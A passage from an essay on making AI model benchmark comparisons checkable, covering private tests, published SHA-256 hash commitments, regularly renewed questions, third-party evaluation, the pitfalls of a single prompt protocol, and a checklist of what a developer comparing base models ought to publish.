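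Requiring people to request access to test questions is a weak compromise between privacy and outside checking. GPQA did this to keep its questions out of training data, but Open Evals still reports signs of contamination. There are four better ways to combine some privacy with some checking.

A trusted independent group can hold the questions and run the models. This works well for models with open weights, but testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Biderman and colleagues point out that testing through paid interfaces is expensive for independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. If the developer pays instead, the group has a reason to please it. A third party can also check only part of a comparison, as Fireworks did with the probabilities of Magic's rivals.

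Some tests get new questions regularly. The AIME mathematics competition has new problems every year, at about the same difficulty. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records the date of each problem, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training. This comparison depends on developers being honest about when their training data ends. New tests can also be too small. A single AIME set, for example, is too small to distinguish two similar models. Held-out text is easier to renew, because people publish plenty of new papers and code every month. With both questions and text, testers must rerun the older models each time they renew the material.

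A developer can publish a hash of its test before training a model and release the test after announcing the results. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file changes the string completely. Anyone can hash the released file and compare the two strings to confirm that the developer didn't edit the test to suit its model.

A developer that publishes a hash to commit to a test should use a strong function such as SHA-256. Zenodo, the archive that hosts the EleutherAI harness, lists a hash made with the older MD5 function. MD5 can detect a damaged download, but people know how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Even a SHA-256 hash doesn't prove that the developer kept the test out of its training data. A developer could also publish hashes for 20 tests and release only the one its model did best on. To prevent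 this, the developer should say in advance how many tests there are and report the results of all of them.

Once a developer has finished with a test, it can publish the questions or text. Outsiders can then run competing open models on the same material, look for mistakes and judge whether the test favoured the developer's model. Models trained later may have seen the published material, which makes the test unreliable for them, but this matters little to a developer that writes new tests for each generation, as Magic does. Copyright can prevent release, and few companies will publish a test that contains their own source code.

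These methods work best together. Magic could have published hashes of its newly written tests before running its largest model on them, then released whatever text it had the right to share. Outsiders could then have checked DeepSeek V4 Pro's losses on that text to the third decimal place. A third party with access to Magic's weights would still have had to check the losses of Magic's model.

### What outsiders can check

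The table ranks recent comparisons from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Weights | Test | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | Mostly public | Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5 32B in Ai2's tests | Nearly every score, and whether Olmo's training data contained the questions |
| All open | Text available only on request | Ivanov's comparison of 19 open models | The exact losses if they get the text, or the general pattern on similar text |
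| Both closed | Public | Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU | The finished models' scores, while the companies sell access to the same versions |
| One closed, one open | Private | Magic's model and DeepSeek V4 Pro | The open model's loss, but only on similar text |
| Both closed | Private | OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves | Only whether the published figures are consistent with one another |

A comparison that is easy to check can still be unfair. The worked example in Marin's documentation compares Marin's 32-billion-parameter model with Qwen3 32B. Both can be downloaded, but Qwen3 32B is available only in its post-trained version, which puts it at a disadvantage in a comparison of losses. An outsider can discover this in a few minutes from the model's page, but might never find out if both models were closed.

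A comparison may be correct even if it is hard to check. Microsoft AI's private tests were more credible because its own model lost, but companies seldom announce such results, so readers can't count on that kind of evidence. When a claim matters for a large investment or a safety agreement, the company should have to make it easier to check, for instance by letting an outside group run the base model.

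### Objections to a single protocol

Using the same protocol for every model can favour some of them. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from EleutherAI, on the easier part of ARC. It scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% with lettered options, about the same as guessing. EleutherAI had trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. If lettered options had been the standard format at the time, researchers might have concluded that the Pile was worthless and spent months looking for the fault.

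OLMES deals with this problem by counting the better of a model's scores in two formats. No short list of formats will suit every model, though, so testers should also read a sample of the answers. Reading what 01.AI's models wrote for GSM8K would have shown that the software was cutting their answers off. The harness can save every answer for this purpose.

People also tune models to popular protocols. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to suit the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the characters that particular versions of the harness put between solved examples. This raised the models' rankings without making them more capable. Testers can make such tuning harder by using several prompts and keeping some secret until after the test. Secret prompts need the same safeguards as secret questions, such as a hash published in advance. These precautions seem worthwhile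 for a major public ranking, but probably not for a developer's routine tests.

Protocols also go out of date. The Open LLM Leaderboard needed new tests after a year, and OLMES leaves out the written mathematics and code that now matter most. Correcting a mistake in a test also means that new scores can't be compared with old ones. This is a serious problem for someone maintaining a ranking of thousands of models, but a minor one for someone comparing two models, who can run both again with the corrected version.

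A developer comparing two models can use an imperfect or temporary protocol, but should choose it before seeing the results, apply it to both models and publish it in enough detail for others to repeat the test and try alternatives.

### What to publish with a claim

Biderman and colleagues ask developers to release their evaluation code and prompts, and to say how much they adjusted the prompts and on which models. A developer that claims to match a rival's base model should publish:

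- The exact checkpoint of each model, with a version number or hash, and whether it came before or after mid-training or post-training.
- The prompts, solved examples, scoring rules and settings, with the version of the evaluation harness.
- The software, chips, batch size and numerical precision used to run each model.
- How many checkpoints and prompts it tried for its own model and for the rival.
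- Every test it ran, including those it lost, with the rival's own published score beside the developer's measurement.
- The result for each question, or the loss and number of bytes for each document, so that others can calculate the margin of error.
- How it searched its training data for the test, and what it found.
- For private tests, the source and date of the material, a hash published in advance, and a date for releasing the text or the reason it can't.
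- For claims about efficiency, the number of active parameters and training tokens for both models, and how it calculated the compute.
- Which results an outside group reproduced, and whether that group ran the developer's own model or only the rival's.
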